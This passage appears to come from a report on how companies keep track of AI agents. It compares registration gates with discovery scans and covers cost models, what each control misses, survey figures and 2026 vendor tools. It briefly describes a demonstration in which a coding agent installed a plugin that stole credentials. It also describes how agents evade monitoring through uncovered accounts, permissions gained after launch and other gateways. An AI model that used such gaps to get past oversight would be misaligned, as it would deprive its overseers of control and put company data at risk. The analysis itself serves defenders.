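The dwell-time formula also assumes that scans are independent of each other, so a workload missed on Monday still has an 80% chance of being found on Tuesday. That would be reasonable if the scan missed workloads because of passing problems, such as a server that was slow to respond. But the assumption fails if the scan always finds the same 80% of workloads and never finds the other 20%, perhaps because they run under a program name it does not recognize.

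The scan's sensitivity is still 0.8, and a test using newly started workloads would give the same result in both cases. In the first case, about three unregistered workloads are running on an average day. In the second, four a day get past the gate and the scan never finds one in five of them. That adds 0.8 a day, so 24 have accumulated after 30 days, along with one or two that are waiting for their first scan. Scanning every hour would catch those one or two sooner but would not find the 24.

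A shared blind spot is a place or kind of activity that neither the gate nor the scan covers. The gate may lead people to use one. In the earlier example, it refuses 196 attempts a day, and some of the people it refuses will look for another way to do their work. Suppose they retry about 1% of those attempts in a cloud account that neither control covers. About two more unregistered workloads then start every day, and the company's system will never stop or find them.

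After t days, the number of unregistered workloads running is about:

200 × (1 − 0.98) × 0.75 + 2t = 3 + 2t

After 30 days the total is 63, of which 60 are in the blind spot. If the company paid for a gate that stopped every attempt it received and a continuous scan that missed nothing within its range, it would remove the other three but not the 60. The number in the blind spot would still reach 730 after a year.

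Neither control's records would show this, since the gate would still report about 196 refusals a day and the scan would still find about four workloads. About 1% of the workloads people try to start each day would be in the blind spot, but after a month these would make up 95% of the unregistered workloads running.

Extending one of the controls to the missing account would be enough. If the existing daily scan covered that account, with no change in sensitivity or frequency, the number of unregistered workloads there would fall from 60 to an average of 1.5, provided the scan could recognize them.

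## What each kind of control costs

According to the usual account, a preventive control costs most when a company installs it, while a detective control is a continuing expense. To set up a registration gate, somebody has to write the software, connect it to the systems it covers and enter the existing workloads in the registry. After that, checking each launch costs almost nothing. A discovery scan costs money every time it runs, and somebody has to investigate what it finds.

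The company also has to keep maintaining the gate and dealing with its false refusals. Maintenance includes connecting each new system to the gate and updating the registry as owners leave and purposes change. A false refusal occurs when the gate blocks a workload it should have allowed, perhaps because an engineer renamed an agent and the registry still has the old name.

False refusals can cost more than the gate. Suppose a gate costs $300,000 to build and $500 a day to maintain, or $482,500 in the first year. People start 2,000 registered workloads a day, the gate wrongly refuses 1% of them, and each false refusal wastes about $100 of somebody's time. These refusals cost $2,000 a day, or $730,000 in the first year. If the gate breaks down, the company also has to either stop all launches or let them all through.

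Detection also takes work to set up. A scan needs permission to read every account it searches and a way to match what it finds with the registry. False alarms take time to investigate, and as Cushing's formula showed, staff sometimes respond to them by breaking something that was working. But a workload can usually keep running while someone investigates an alarm, whereas a false refusal delays work immediately.

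The largest drawback of relying on detection is the harm that workloads do before anyone finds them, which may not appear in the security team's budget. Engineers complain quickly when the gate refuses their agents, but nobody reports the leaks it prevents, so a company that judges its gate by complaints will probably make it too lax.

### How often to scan

A company can save money by scanning less often, but unregistered workloads will then run for longer. Auditors face a similar choice about when to check an account, which Richard Morey and David Dittman modeled in *Management Science* in 1986. For scans, the formula for mean dwell time gives a simple version of the trade-off:

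Daily cost = K/T + n·h·T(1/s − 1/2)

K is the cost of one scan, T is the number of days between scans, and s is the scan's sensitivity. On average, n unregistered workloads start each day, and each does h dollars of harm per day until an engineer removes it. Scanning less often reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal:

T = √(K / (n·h·(1/s − 1/2)))

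Suppose a scan costs $300 and has a sensitivity of 0.8, and each unregistered workload does $100 of harm a day. If the gate lets four of these workloads through each day, the company should scan once a day, and scans and harm would total $600 a day. Without the gate, 200 would start each day, and the company should scan about every 3.4 hours, for a total of about $4,240 a day.

The gate therefore saves about $3,640 a day. Upkeep and false refusals cost $2,500 a day, which leaves $1,140, enough to repay the cost of building the gate in about nine months. But if the gate wrongly refused 2% of registered workloads instead of 1%, upkeep and false refusals would cost $4,500 a day, and the company would be better off without it. GAO may well be right that preventive controls are generally the most cost-efficient, but that depends on how often they block legitimate work.

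The square root in the formula limits how much scanning a good gate can replace. This gate reduces the number of unregistered workloads by a factor of 50 but makes the best interval between scans only about seven times longer. The company also needs an estimate of n to use the formula, which it cannot get from the gate's log of refusals.

The calculation assumes that harm builds up steadily. If each workload also does $50 of harm as soon as it starts, more frequent scans cannot reduce the initial harm. It adds $200 a day with the gate and $10,000 a day without it, so the gate would be worth having even if it wrongly refused 2% of registered workloads.

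### Prevention as a stock, detection as a flow

The number of unregistered workloads and the harm they do may change if somebody is deliberately trying to get past the controls. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) considers an attacker whose AI tools keep improving. It describes detection as a flow, which the defender has to keep paying for because monitoring goes out of date as attacks change, and prevention as a stock, which lasts once built.

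Suppose that keeping up with the attacker's present capability costs D per period, and that this capability grows at a rate g. The defender discounts future costs at a rate i, so a payment counts for less the later it falls due. If g is less than i, the total cost of detection in today's money is:

D / (i − g)

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, D is 0.5 and i is 10%. Detection costs 5 units if the attacker does not improve, 8 if the attacker improves by 3.75% per period, and 50 if the attacker improves by 9%. Removing the dangerous ability costs 2 units in every case. A defender with a budget of 8 units can therefore always afford removal, but can afford detection only if the attacker improves by no more than 3.75% per period.

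A preventive control is a one-time expense only if it removes a capability outright, such as by deleting a destructive tool or revoking a password that an agent needs. If an agent has no means of paying suppliers, even a skilled attacker cannot manipulate it into paying one. Even then, a company should count the value of the work the agent can no longer do, which it loses for as long as it would have used the agent.

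Most preventive controls, including a registration gate, only make an unauthorized action harder. Nagaraj and Lee show that the defender has to keep adding to this kind of prevention as the attacker improves. If a more capable attacker also opens new routes, the cost of prevention grows without limit as g approaches i, just as the cost of detection does. Prevention's relative advantage grows without limit only if no new routes appear. For a registration gate, a new route might be another cloud account where agents can run, and companies open new accounts often.

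Comparing the two costs is also less informative than it looks, because the money buys different things. In the model, detection limits reversible harm, while removal eliminates a source of irreversible harm. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this and present the comparison as showing what a budget can cover, not which control is better value.

They also conclude, more strongly, that a defender dividing a fixed budget between prevention and detection should spend nothing on detection once the attacker is capable enough. This follows partly from an assumption that detection diverts the attacker's effort towards harm that nobody can detect or reverse. Each extra unit of money multiplies the capability threshold by about 7.4, so a well-funded defender should still buy some detection against all but the most capable attackers.

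The model also omits the value of detection in revealing that a preventive control has stopped working. This is a good reason to keep spending something on detection, even if most of the budget should go to prevention.

When an attack can spread between companies, each company pays the full cost of its own prevention but shares the benefit with others, so it spends too little. In a simulated network of 200 firms, requiring each to invest the amount that was best for the whole group reduced expected harm by 39.1%. The simulation used invented figures, but the same problem arose at Knight Capital, whose faulty orders also affected other investors.

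### What it takes to deter an attacker

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models an attacker who decides whether attacking is worth the effort. In a Stackelberg model, one player commits to a choice and the other sees it before responding. Here the defender decides how much to invest in finding flaws and in repairing the damage, and the attacker then decides how hard to look for a flaw.

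The defender finds and fixes flaws at a rate m. If the attacker finds one first, the defender repairs the compromised system at a rate μ, so the compromise lasts 1/μ on average. The attacker gains v for each unit of time that it lasts. With effort a, the attacker finds flaws at a rate ra and pays ca, so the expected profit is:

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

The fraction is the probability that the attacker finds the flaw first. Starting from no effort, a little effort brings in vr/(mμ) per unit and costs c per unit. Further effort brings in less and less, so the attacker has no reason to start if the first unit does not pay. The condition for deterrence is therefore:

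m × μ ≥ vr/c

To deter the attacker, the defender's rates of discovery and repair, multiplied together, must at least equal the value of a compromise (v) times the attacker's skill at searching (r), divided by the cost of searching (c). A higher rate of one can make up for a lower rate of the other. In Majumdar and Chavan's main example, v is 4 and r and c are both 1, so the product has to reach 4. The defender starts with both rates at 1, and the attacker gets in half of the time. Doubling both rates would deter the attacker, as would quadrupling either one.

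Deterrence may still cost more than it is worth. Suppose the defender loses 8 for each unit of time under compromise. Full deterrence is then the best choice if raising the discovery rate by one costs at most 1, or if raising the repair rate by one costs at most 0.25. If discovery costs at least 2 and repair at least 6, it is best to buy neither. Between these extremes, it is best to invest in one or both and accept some successful attacks. For example, if discovery costs 1.5 and repair costs 2, the attacker still gets in a third of the time.

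When a defender invests in both discovery and repair but cannot justify full deterrence, cheaper repair leads it to buy faster repair and cut back on discovery. Compromises then become shorter but no less frequent. To see the improvement, a company would have to measure how long incidents lasted as well as count them.

"Discovery" in this model means finding a flaw before an attacker uses it, so it helps prevent the break-in. A discovery scan for unregistered workloads would mainly raise the repair rate, by helping engineers end a compromise sooner. The condition is useful for thinking about attackers who study a company's defenses and decide whether an attack is worthwhile, though its numbers are invented too. It has little relevance to an analyst who forgot to register an agent.

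### Whether better detection reduces the need for prevention

Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn (2025), in *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals*, argue that a defender should spend more on prevention when its sensors are more accurate, although one might expect the reverse. In their model, the defender divides a fixed budget between protecting computers beforehand and cleaning them up after an attack. An imperfect sensor on each computer reports whether an attacker has compromised it.

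The explanation is that accurate sensors direct cleaning to the right computers, so the defender wastes less money on healthy ones and can spend the savings on protection. The published proof is incomplete because it covers only what the defender learns from an alarm. A more accurate sensor also makes the absence of an alarm stronger evidence that a computer is healthy, and on average the two effects cancel out. The numerical results for a budget of 10 show the claimed pattern, but it is less certain that the pattern holds generally.

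This model also treats sensors as free, so it covers how a company should divide its remaining money once it has a detector, not whether to buy a better one. *Cyber Risk Management and Mitigation via Controlled Stochastic SIS Dynamics* (2025) models attacks as infections spreading through a network and finds that the best strategy shifts effort from cleanup to risk management as cleanup becomes more expensive. If infections themselves become more costly, the best strategy increases both.

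### How people respond to controls

Controls can also reduce how much effort people put into their work. Herz and Zihlmann (2025), in *Adverse effects of control?*, studied 693 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short online jobs. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. They received $1 for extracting information from 20 pictures of lacrosse matches, and could skip any picture by declaring it unreadable. They then did a second set on the same terms, except that about half of them would not be paid if they declared more than eight pictures unreadable, when only two actually were.

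The limit reduced the number of correctly handled pictures by 5.5%. The number fell by 20.5% for the hardest third of the readable pictures and did not change significantly for the easiest third. The half of workers who had spent longer on the first set, which Herz and Zihlmann took as a sign of motivation, did 8.7% worse under the limit, while the other half showed no significant change.

The control succeeded by its own measure, because workers skipped fewer readable pictures. But the number of pictures they transcribed wrongly rose by 16.8%, and the limit did not cover errors. An employer who looked only at skipped pictures would have concluded that the work was improving.

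A registry could go wrong in the same way. Engineers might register more agents but enter "data processing" as the purpose of every one. The registry would look more complete but be less useful for deciding which agents were safe to stop. This is speculation, but a company could test it by comparing samples of entries from before and after it introduces a gate.

Herz and Zihlmann chose a control that was easy to evade because they wanted to isolate its negative effects. They expect moderately effective controls to improve performance overall. They also introduced the limit partway through a working relationship, which may have suggested distrust. People who join a company that already has a gate may not mind it. The experiment also doesn't compare prevention with detection, because everyone with a limit had the same one.

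A related worry is that controls might make people behave less ethically by wearing down their self-control, which the theory of ego depletion treats as a limited resource. In *The Effects of Different Types of Internal Controls on Employee Self-Control*, Allen, Heninger and colleagues (2019) ran three experiments with 462 participants, comparing preventive controls, detective controls with immediate feedback and detective controls with delayed feedback. They found no significant differences in self-control or ethical judgment. This does not contradict Herz and Zihlmann's result, since people can put less effort into their work without becoming less honest. Prompt feedback may also have a practical benefit. If a scan finds an analyst's unregistered agent within the hour and messages her, she can register it while she still remembers what it does.

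These experiments concern the people who build, deploy and register AI workloads. They provide no evidence about how an AI agent behaves when a gate refuses it. Even for people, the percentages probably don't transfer from workers paid $1 for a short job to salaried engineers. But a small effect could matter. If a company employs 100 engineers at $800 a day each, a gate that reduces their output by 1% costs it another $800 a day, which would use up most of the $1,140 that the gate saved in the earlier example.

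### Choosing the balance

Four things should determine the balance between prevention and detection: how severe the harm could be, how much of it can be undone, how quickly it happens, and what a false refusal costs. They fit into one rule. A company should block an action in advance if:

q × D > (1 − q) × F

Here q is the probability that the action is harmful, and F is the loss from refusing it when it is harmless. D is the damage that would remain after detective and corrective controls were applied. D is larger when the harm is severe, and also when it is fast or irreversible, because less can be saved by the time somebody finds the problem.

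Suppose one unregistered agent in 100 is harmful and a false refusal costs $100. Blocking is then worthwhile if D, the damage that a scan and response would fail to prevent, is more than $9,900. If an agent could do $50,000 of damage but a scan and a quick response would prevent 90% of it, D is only $5,000, and the company should let such agents start and rely on the scan. If the response team took a week, D might be close to $50,000, and the company should block them.

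The company should also include harm to other people in D, or it will spend too little on prevention, as in the simulated network of firms. F should include any loss of effort, as well as the risk that people whose work the gate blocks will move it somewhere the company cannot see. The rule leaves out the cost of building and running the gate. To include it, the company can divide that cost by the number of launches and add the result to the right-hand side.

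Applied to some common actions, the rule gives different answers:

| What the agent does | Damage left after detection | Cost of a false refusal | Suggested balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes summaries in an internal folder | Low, because someone can delete them | Low | Rely mainly on a daily scan |
| Sends customer data to outside addresses | High, because nobody can retrieve every copy | Moderate | Block unapproved transfers and scan for other routes |
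| Pays suppliers | High once the bank cannot recall a payment | Moderate, since most suppliers can wait a day | Hold payments for approval and reconcile daily |
| Stops fraudulent card payments | Moderate | High, because fraud continues while the agent is off | Let it start, alert its owner at once and check it within minutes |

Holding an action is often better than refusing it, because a delay usually does less harm than a refusal and still gives somebody time to check. Holding works for supplier payments but not for card payments, where the customer is waiting at the till.

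*When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about false alarms. It models how an organization can catch insiders stealing data by planting honeypots, which are decoys that employees have no legitimate reason to open. The model weighs missed and late detection against disruption to innocent employees. As the harm from an attack grows relative to the harm from a false detection, the arrangement with the least total harm can use more decoys and accept a higher chance of flagging an innocent person. Monitoring for longer does not always help, because it also adds false detections.

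When the harm is rare and very large, q multiplied by D is the hardest number to estimate. A company that has never had a serious leak has almost no data on how likely one is, so applying the rule can lead to either decision, depending on the guess. If F is small, leaning towards blocking is sensible in such cases, because a mistaken refusal does little harm and a mistaken approval could be ruinous.

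Some companies judge their balance of preventive and detective controls by a single figure. APQC's *Achieving the Right Mix of Preventive and Detective Controls* (2025), an article for finance executives, recommends using the percentage of primary controls that are detective. This figure is easy to calculate and might show that a company has hardly any detective controls. But a company could have the right percentage and still be scanning for faulty summaries every hour while letting any agent email the customer table.

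## What a registration gate and a discovery scan each cover

A registration gate covers launches that pass through it, as they happen, while a discovery scan covers workloads that have left a trace in the records it reads. A company usually wants to know whether it has approved every AI workload now running, and neither control establishes that directly.

### One launch through the gate

For example, an engineer has built an agent that emails customers about overdue invoices. Her company starts its programs through a deployment service that includes the registration gate. At 9:14 on Monday, she asks the service to start the agent. Her request includes the agent's name, code version and settings, and the account it will run under.

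The gate first checks who is asking. Anyone can type the name of a registered agent, so the gate needs a credential that is hard to copy, such as a token signed by the company's login service. It needs one for the engineer and ideally another for the agent, but many agents have none of their own. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) quotes George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, as saying that agents use the user's identity. In that case the gate can verify which engineer is asking, but not which agent she is starting. This may improve, as KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that AWS has previewed a separate identity for each agent.

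Next, the gate looks in the registry for an entry with the agent's identifier. It should also confirm that somebody has approved the entry, that the approval is still in force, and that it applies to this version of the code. A gate that checks only the identifier would let version 9 start because version 2 had been approved.

If everything matches, the service starts the agent. If something does not match, the gate blocks the launch. It should show the engineer what was wrong, because an engineer who sees only "access denied" is more likely to look for another way to run her agent.

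Whatever the decision, the gate records it along with the time, the engineer, the agent and the version. It should also keep a copy of the registry entry as it stood at 9:14. Otherwise, if someone edits the agent's purpose on Thursday, an investigator cannot tell what the company approved on Monday.

### What the launch record proves

The record shows that an approved entry matched the agent when it started, but not that the entry was true. It gives the company an owner to call and a stated purpose to compare with what the agent does.

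A gate with access to the staff directory can reject an entry whose owner has left. A gate can also flag an agent that is supposed to summarize complaints but requests permission to pay suppliers. But it cannot establish that an agent registered to send invoice reminders will send nothing else, because that depends on what happens after launch. The security company Check Point plans to compare what registered agents are meant to do with what they actually do. It describes the plan in *Manage agents, tools and skills at scale with AWS Agent Registry*, an AWS blog post cited here from a copy by HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college.

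The agent may also change after it starts. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that updates and new prompts can alter an agent, and that new integrations can widen what it reaches. These changes may happen without another launch. In a demonstration that Columbus describes, the coding agent Claude Code installed a plugin from a public repository. The plugin set up a small local server that stole credentials every time the agent used a tool. The agent's name, owner and purpose in a registry would have been the same before and after the installation.

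One partial remedy is to store a fingerprint of the agent, a short code computed from its files that changes if the files do. Another is to make each permission to run expire after, say, seven days, so that every agent must pass the gate again to keep running. Neither covers instructions that an agent fetches while running, or a model that the supplier updates on its own servers.

Workloads that were already running when the company introduced the gate have no launch record, and the gate checks them only when they restart. If there were 400 of them and 5% of those remaining restarted each week, about 216 would still be unchecked after twelve weeks. The real number would probably be higher, because some programs restart every few days and others run for years. The long-running programs are also the most likely to have owners who have left the company.

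The gate's record omits any workload that started by another route, unless the company has made the gate a reference monitor that every launch must pass through. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, organizations most often found unexpected agents in internal scripting environments, AI platforms, online business software with built-in automation, and workflows that developers had made for themselves. Some of these involve no launch that a company could intercept. For example, when an employee turns on an automation feature in a sales tool, the agent runs on the supplier's computers, and the company's deployment service never receives a request.

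### Where a scan gets its evidence

A discovery scan has to detect AI workloads from the traces they leave, because they carry no label it can search for. Five kinds of record are useful for this, and each has its own gaps.

A cloud provider keeps an inventory of the servers, functions and containers (packaged programs) in each account, whoever created them. The inventory shows that a container exists, but not whether it has an agent inside. *Agentless Discovery*, documentation from the vendor Ascend, describes a scanner that looks for agents. The customer lets the scanner read an AWS account, and it searches the account's logs, functions, containers and API endpoints (the addresses where programs accept requests) for signs of an agent, such as calls to a language model or the use of software for building agents. It cannot search an account it has no permission to read. A scan of this kind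 may also miss a program that reaches its model through an internal relay, and it may flag one that contains agent software but never uses it.

Inventories and logs can reveal short jobs that a snapshot of running programs would probably miss. An instantaneous daily scan has about a 0.7% chance of taking place during a ten-minute job. A scan that reads the whole day's logs can find the job whenever it ran, provided the job wrote a log entry and nobody deleted it. If the job runs on a schedule, the inventory may list that schedule even between runs.

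The second source is security software on employees' machines, which can report which programs are present and running, including those an employee installed privately. This software often works from a list of known products and misses agents that are not on it. Microsoft (2026) names just seven agents that its preview tool can detect. The software also has to be installed on the machine where the agent runs, so it usually can't detect agents on personal laptops or agents that run on a supplier's servers and are viewed in a browser. Finding a coding agent on a laptop also reveals little about its work, because the same program might both tidy documents and alter a customer database.

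The third source is network traffic to model providers. A company can record which of its machines connect to known providers, how often, and how much data they send. Connections at 3 a.m. every night suggest a scheduled job, since few people use a chatbot that regularly at that hour. During the day it is harder to tell an agent from an employee using a chatbot, especially if encryption hides the content. Traffic records miss models that run on an employee's own machine. They also miss business software that calls a model from its supplier's servers, because the company can observe only the connection to the supplier.

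Access grants help find remote agents. An agent needs permission to read the company's email or customer table wherever it runs, and the company's systems list the keys, service accounts and app permissions they have issued. If an analyst has allowed an unfamiliar app to read her mailbox, the list will show it. But an agent that uses the analyst's own login will look like the analyst. The list can also include permissions for agents that stopped running months ago, so a grant is a reason to investigate, not proof that an agent is running now.

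Billing records cover registered and unregistered workloads alike, as long as the company pays. If a month's bill for a model is $46,000 and the registered workloads account for $41,000, somebody should find out what used the other $5,000. The bill may not help much with that if several agents share a key. It also arrives late, and it leaves out free accounts, personal subscriptions and models that the company runs on its own machines. A flat monthly fee hides extra use altogether. (The spending limits that AWS has previewed for its model service, according to KBY Technologies, would be preventive with respect to overspending, since a limit can stop the next dollar.)

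Because the gaps differ, a scan that combines several sources covers much more than a scan of one. For example, an analyst might run an agent on a company laptop and pay for it himself. The agent won't appear in the cloud inventory or the bill, but the software on the laptop and the network records will probably show it. If he moves the agent to his home computer, neither of those will show it, and the access records offer the best chance of finding it. If he emails himself the customer table and runs the agent on that copy, none of the five sources will show the agent, and the email is the best remaining evidence.

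### Why the scan cannot borrow the gate's records

A scan that checks only the workloads listed in the registry cannot find unregistered ones. Suppose the registry has 140 entries and the scan checks whether each is running. It finds 131 running and reports no unregistered workloads, but it would report the same if there were 900, because it looked only for workloads on the list. The nine entries that were not running are worth correcting, but that serves a different objective.

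The gate's log has the same defect, since a workload that went around the gate leaves no entry there.

The problem can be less obvious when the scan collects its own evidence but gets its list of places to search from the team that runs the gate. The scan may examine every program in twelve cloud accounts and miss a thirteenth that isn't on the list. A better starting point is a list kept for another purpose, such as the finance department's record of which cloud accounts the company pays for, or the login service's record of which outside applications employees use. These lists have gaps too, but there is less reason to expect the same ones.

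### Six cases compared

The table assumes that the gate is enforcing and that the scan uses all five sources.

| Case | Registration gate | Discovery scan |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deployment through the company's own service | Checks it and refuses it if it is unregistered | Should find it, which also provides a check on the gate |
| Workload that predates the gate | Does not check it until it restarts | Can find it if it runs somewhere the scan covers |
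| Agent on an employee's personal account | Does not receive the request | May find it through a company laptop, network traffic or an access grant |
| Short-lived job | Checks it however briefly it will run | Often misses it in a snapshot, but may find it in logs, schedules or bills |
| Agent started by another agent | Checks it only if the first agent has to use the deployment service | May find a separate program or cloud resource, but can miss one that runs inside the first agent |
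| Registered agent with new permissions | Does not check it again unless the change requires a new launch | Finds an agent that matches its entry, and notices the change only if it also compares permissions |

The gate is better for short-lived jobs, and the scan is better for workloads that predate the gate. The gate doesn't help with workloads on personal accounts, and the scan has to rely on indirect evidence to find them. A company most worried about these workloads should probably spend money on access records before improving the gate.

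When one agent starts another, the company has to decide what counts as a workload. A research agent might start 50 helpers for four minutes each, several times a day. Registering every helper would produce thousands of entries that nobody reads. It seems more sensible to register the parent and let its helpers run under the same entry, as long as they have no permissions that the parent lacks. Columbus quotes CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, on a similar limit for agents and people, under which an agent's scope "should never be more than the individual that is operating it". Under this registration rule, a helper that obtains its own key to the payment system is an unregistered workload, and a scan of access grants could find it.

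The most deceptive case is a registered agent that has gained new permissions, because both controls can work as designed and still show no problem. An agent approved to read invoices may now be able to pay them, even though its name and owner still match the registry. A scan that only identifies agents won't detect this change. To detect it, the company has to record in the registry what each agent is allowed to do and compare that with what the agent can currently do. Andrew Obadiaru, a former auditor who is now head of security at the testing firm Cobalt, told Columbus that the first step is to identify the agents and map them to their effective permissions.

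### What the 2026 figures count

In September 2026, CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, told the company's conference that a Fortune 500 customer had turned on agent discovery in August and found 18,000 AI agents on its endpoints (devices such as employees' laptops), though it had approved only 300. CrowdStrike sells a product for finding unregistered agents.

The 18,000 agents found and the 300 approved may be counts of different things. The 18,000 included Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Kiro, all tools that help people write software. If 6,000 engineers each had three such tools, a scan could count 18,000 agents while a list of approved products needed only three entries. If the 300 were individual installations, however, the customer had approved only one agent in 60. CrowdStrike would not tell Columbus how many of the other 17,700 were shadow AI, the industry's term for AI that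 employees use without approval. Without that number, one can't judge how badly the customer's approval process was working.

Another of CrowdStrike's figures shows how far definitions can vary. The company told investors that there are now roughly 90 agents per employee, citing outside research it did not identify. At that rate, a company with 18,000 agents would have 200 employees, and nearly all Fortune 500 companies are far larger. The ratio may include cloud agents, which a count of endpoints leaves out. Still, using the two figures in the same calculation would be unwise.

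In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry association) and Token Security (a security vendor), 68% of organizations said they had high visibility into their AI agents and automated workflows, but 82% said that in the past year they had discovered at least one that security or IT staff had not known about. In the same period, 65% reported a security incident involving an agent, and the most common result was data exposure.

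In the survey, 68% of organizations claimed high visibility and 82% had found an agent they hadn't known about. If both percentages describe the same respondents, at least half of the organizations did both. The Cloud Security Alliance sees this as a sign of misplaced confidence. That may be right, but an organization with a good scan is also more likely to find unknown agents than one that never looks. The 82% also doesn't show how many unknown agents each organization found.

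The incident figure also does not show that unknown agents caused the incidents. An approved agent with too many permissions can expose data too, and a registration gate would have let it start. The article about the survey gives no sample size and does not define "agent", and its figure for discoveries includes "workflows", which could be quite simple. The term "agent" can be applied broadly. For example, Microsoft's list of seven shadow agents includes ChatGPT Desktop, which many people would call a chat program, and Ollama Desktop, which is mainly for running models on one's own computer.

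CrowdStrike and Token Security both have a commercial interest in reporting large numbers. The general finding is still very likely right, because agents are easy to start and organizations report finding them in places that a deployment gate would not cover. The figures don't show what share of unregistered agents a scan finds, because nobody knows how many CrowdStrike's customer missed when it found 18,000 on the first day.

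### Products that list, find and block agents

Product names are a poor guide to which of these jobs a product does. AWS Agent Registry, which AWS (2026) made generally available on August 31, is by itself a catalogue rather than a registration gate. Teams publish records of their agents and tools, reviewers approve or reject the records, and other employees search the approved ones for something to reuse. AWS calls it a "fully managed discovery service", but "discovery" here mostly means developers finding useful agents, so a security team needs a different kind of product to find agents nobody told it about.

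Rejected and draft records in this catalogue do not appear in employees' searches, according to HKU SPACE's copy of the AWS post. Caylent, a consulting firm that works with AWS, explains that the agents themselves keep running in their existing environments. A rejected agent may therefore still be emailing customers, though fewer colleagues will come across it.

The catalogue includes a limited scan, which an administrator can use to detect agents on AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, across all of the organization's accounts. Detected agents enter the registry as drafts for review. The scan misses agents that run elsewhere, such as on a laptop or an ordinary server, so the AWS post overstates its coverage in saying that it avoids shadow agents. The catalogue can also hold records of agents built outside AWS, which InfoQ (2026) considers a distinguishing feature, but that doesn't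 mean it can find them. Microsoft and Google Cloud also have agent registries, according to InfoQ.

Entering detected agents as drafts is a good choice. In a CrowdStrike demonstration, by contrast, the product found an engineer's agent and automatically registered it with the company's identity service. This saves work, and an agent with its own identity is easier to track. But if a company treated that record as approval, every agent would be approved as soon as the scan found it, and the count of unregistered agents would fall to zero without anyone deciding which ones to allow.

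AWS also has a product much closer to a discovery scan: Continuum, which it describes as a service that finds security risks and helps fix them. Boero (2026), in *AWS lâche les IA Mythos et GPT-6 Cyber sur les agents fantômes*, reports that AWS extended it in December to AI agents that businesses cannot see. AiSeek's *AWS Opens a Gated Preview of Continuum for Agents Across Four Regions* (2026), a machine-written news summary, says the extension looks for agents on AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. The agents do not have to be tagged or registered first, so it avoids the circularity of a scan that starts from the registry. It collects each agent's model, tools and identity, and reports whether the agent's permissions seem broader than its purpose requires, which is the check needed in the case of new permissions.

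Continuum for agents is still a restricted-access preview, and there are no published figures on how many agents it misses. Its stated coverage is limited to three clouds, so it would complement, not replace, a scan of employees' laptops.

Microsoft's shadow AI page, also a preview, covers laptops and combines a scan with limited blocking. The scan works only on devices where Microsoft's security software is active. For each detected agent, the page shows the number of devices and users and the dates of first and latest use. It can also show how much data the agent has sent, but only if the company routes its traffic through another Microsoft service. Administrators can block only one of the seven agents on the list, OpenClaw, and only on Windows devices that the company manages through Microsoft Intune.

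That blocking is preventive, but it works from a list of forbidden programs, whereas a registration gate refuses anything missing from a list of permitted ones. The difference matters most for new products. A registration gate will refuse a newly released agent by default on any system it covers, while a list of forbidden programs will let the agent run until someone adds it to the list.

Two other AWS products also block actions by rule, but they act on what agents do after they start. AgentCore Policy, generally available since March 2026, lets security teams control which tools agents may use without changing the agents' code, according to AWS's *Relevant News for Oregon*. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a newer service, Greenlight, that blocks tool calls that violate company policy. Greenlight uses automated reasoning,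 which applies mathematical logic to prove whether a rule holds in every case that a system allows.

CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article, reports that Greenlight denies access to any tool or network destination that nobody has explicitly approved. Greenlight also checks sequences of calls, so it can catch permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. This makes it better than a registration gate for an objective such as "no agent sends customer data outside the company without approval", because a registration gate may not check an agent again after launch. Greenlight does not meet the objective "no unregistered agent runs", because an unregistered agent can still start.

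Greenlight's proofs also have limits that AWS's documentation acknowledges. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS, notes that the analysis assumes tools report their actions truthfully, so the proof does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". The permissions check covers only the runtime and gateway that the customer names. It does not rule out the agent making tool calls through a different gateway, just as a registration gate does not rule out workloads being launched by another route.

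None of these products, as described, blocks every workload that lacks a registry entry from starting. A company can build such a gate by having its deployment service look for an approved record in a catalogue such as AWS's and stop if there is none. The harder part is removing engineers' permission to start workloads any other way, in every account the company owns, and keeping it removed when someone needs an urgent exception.
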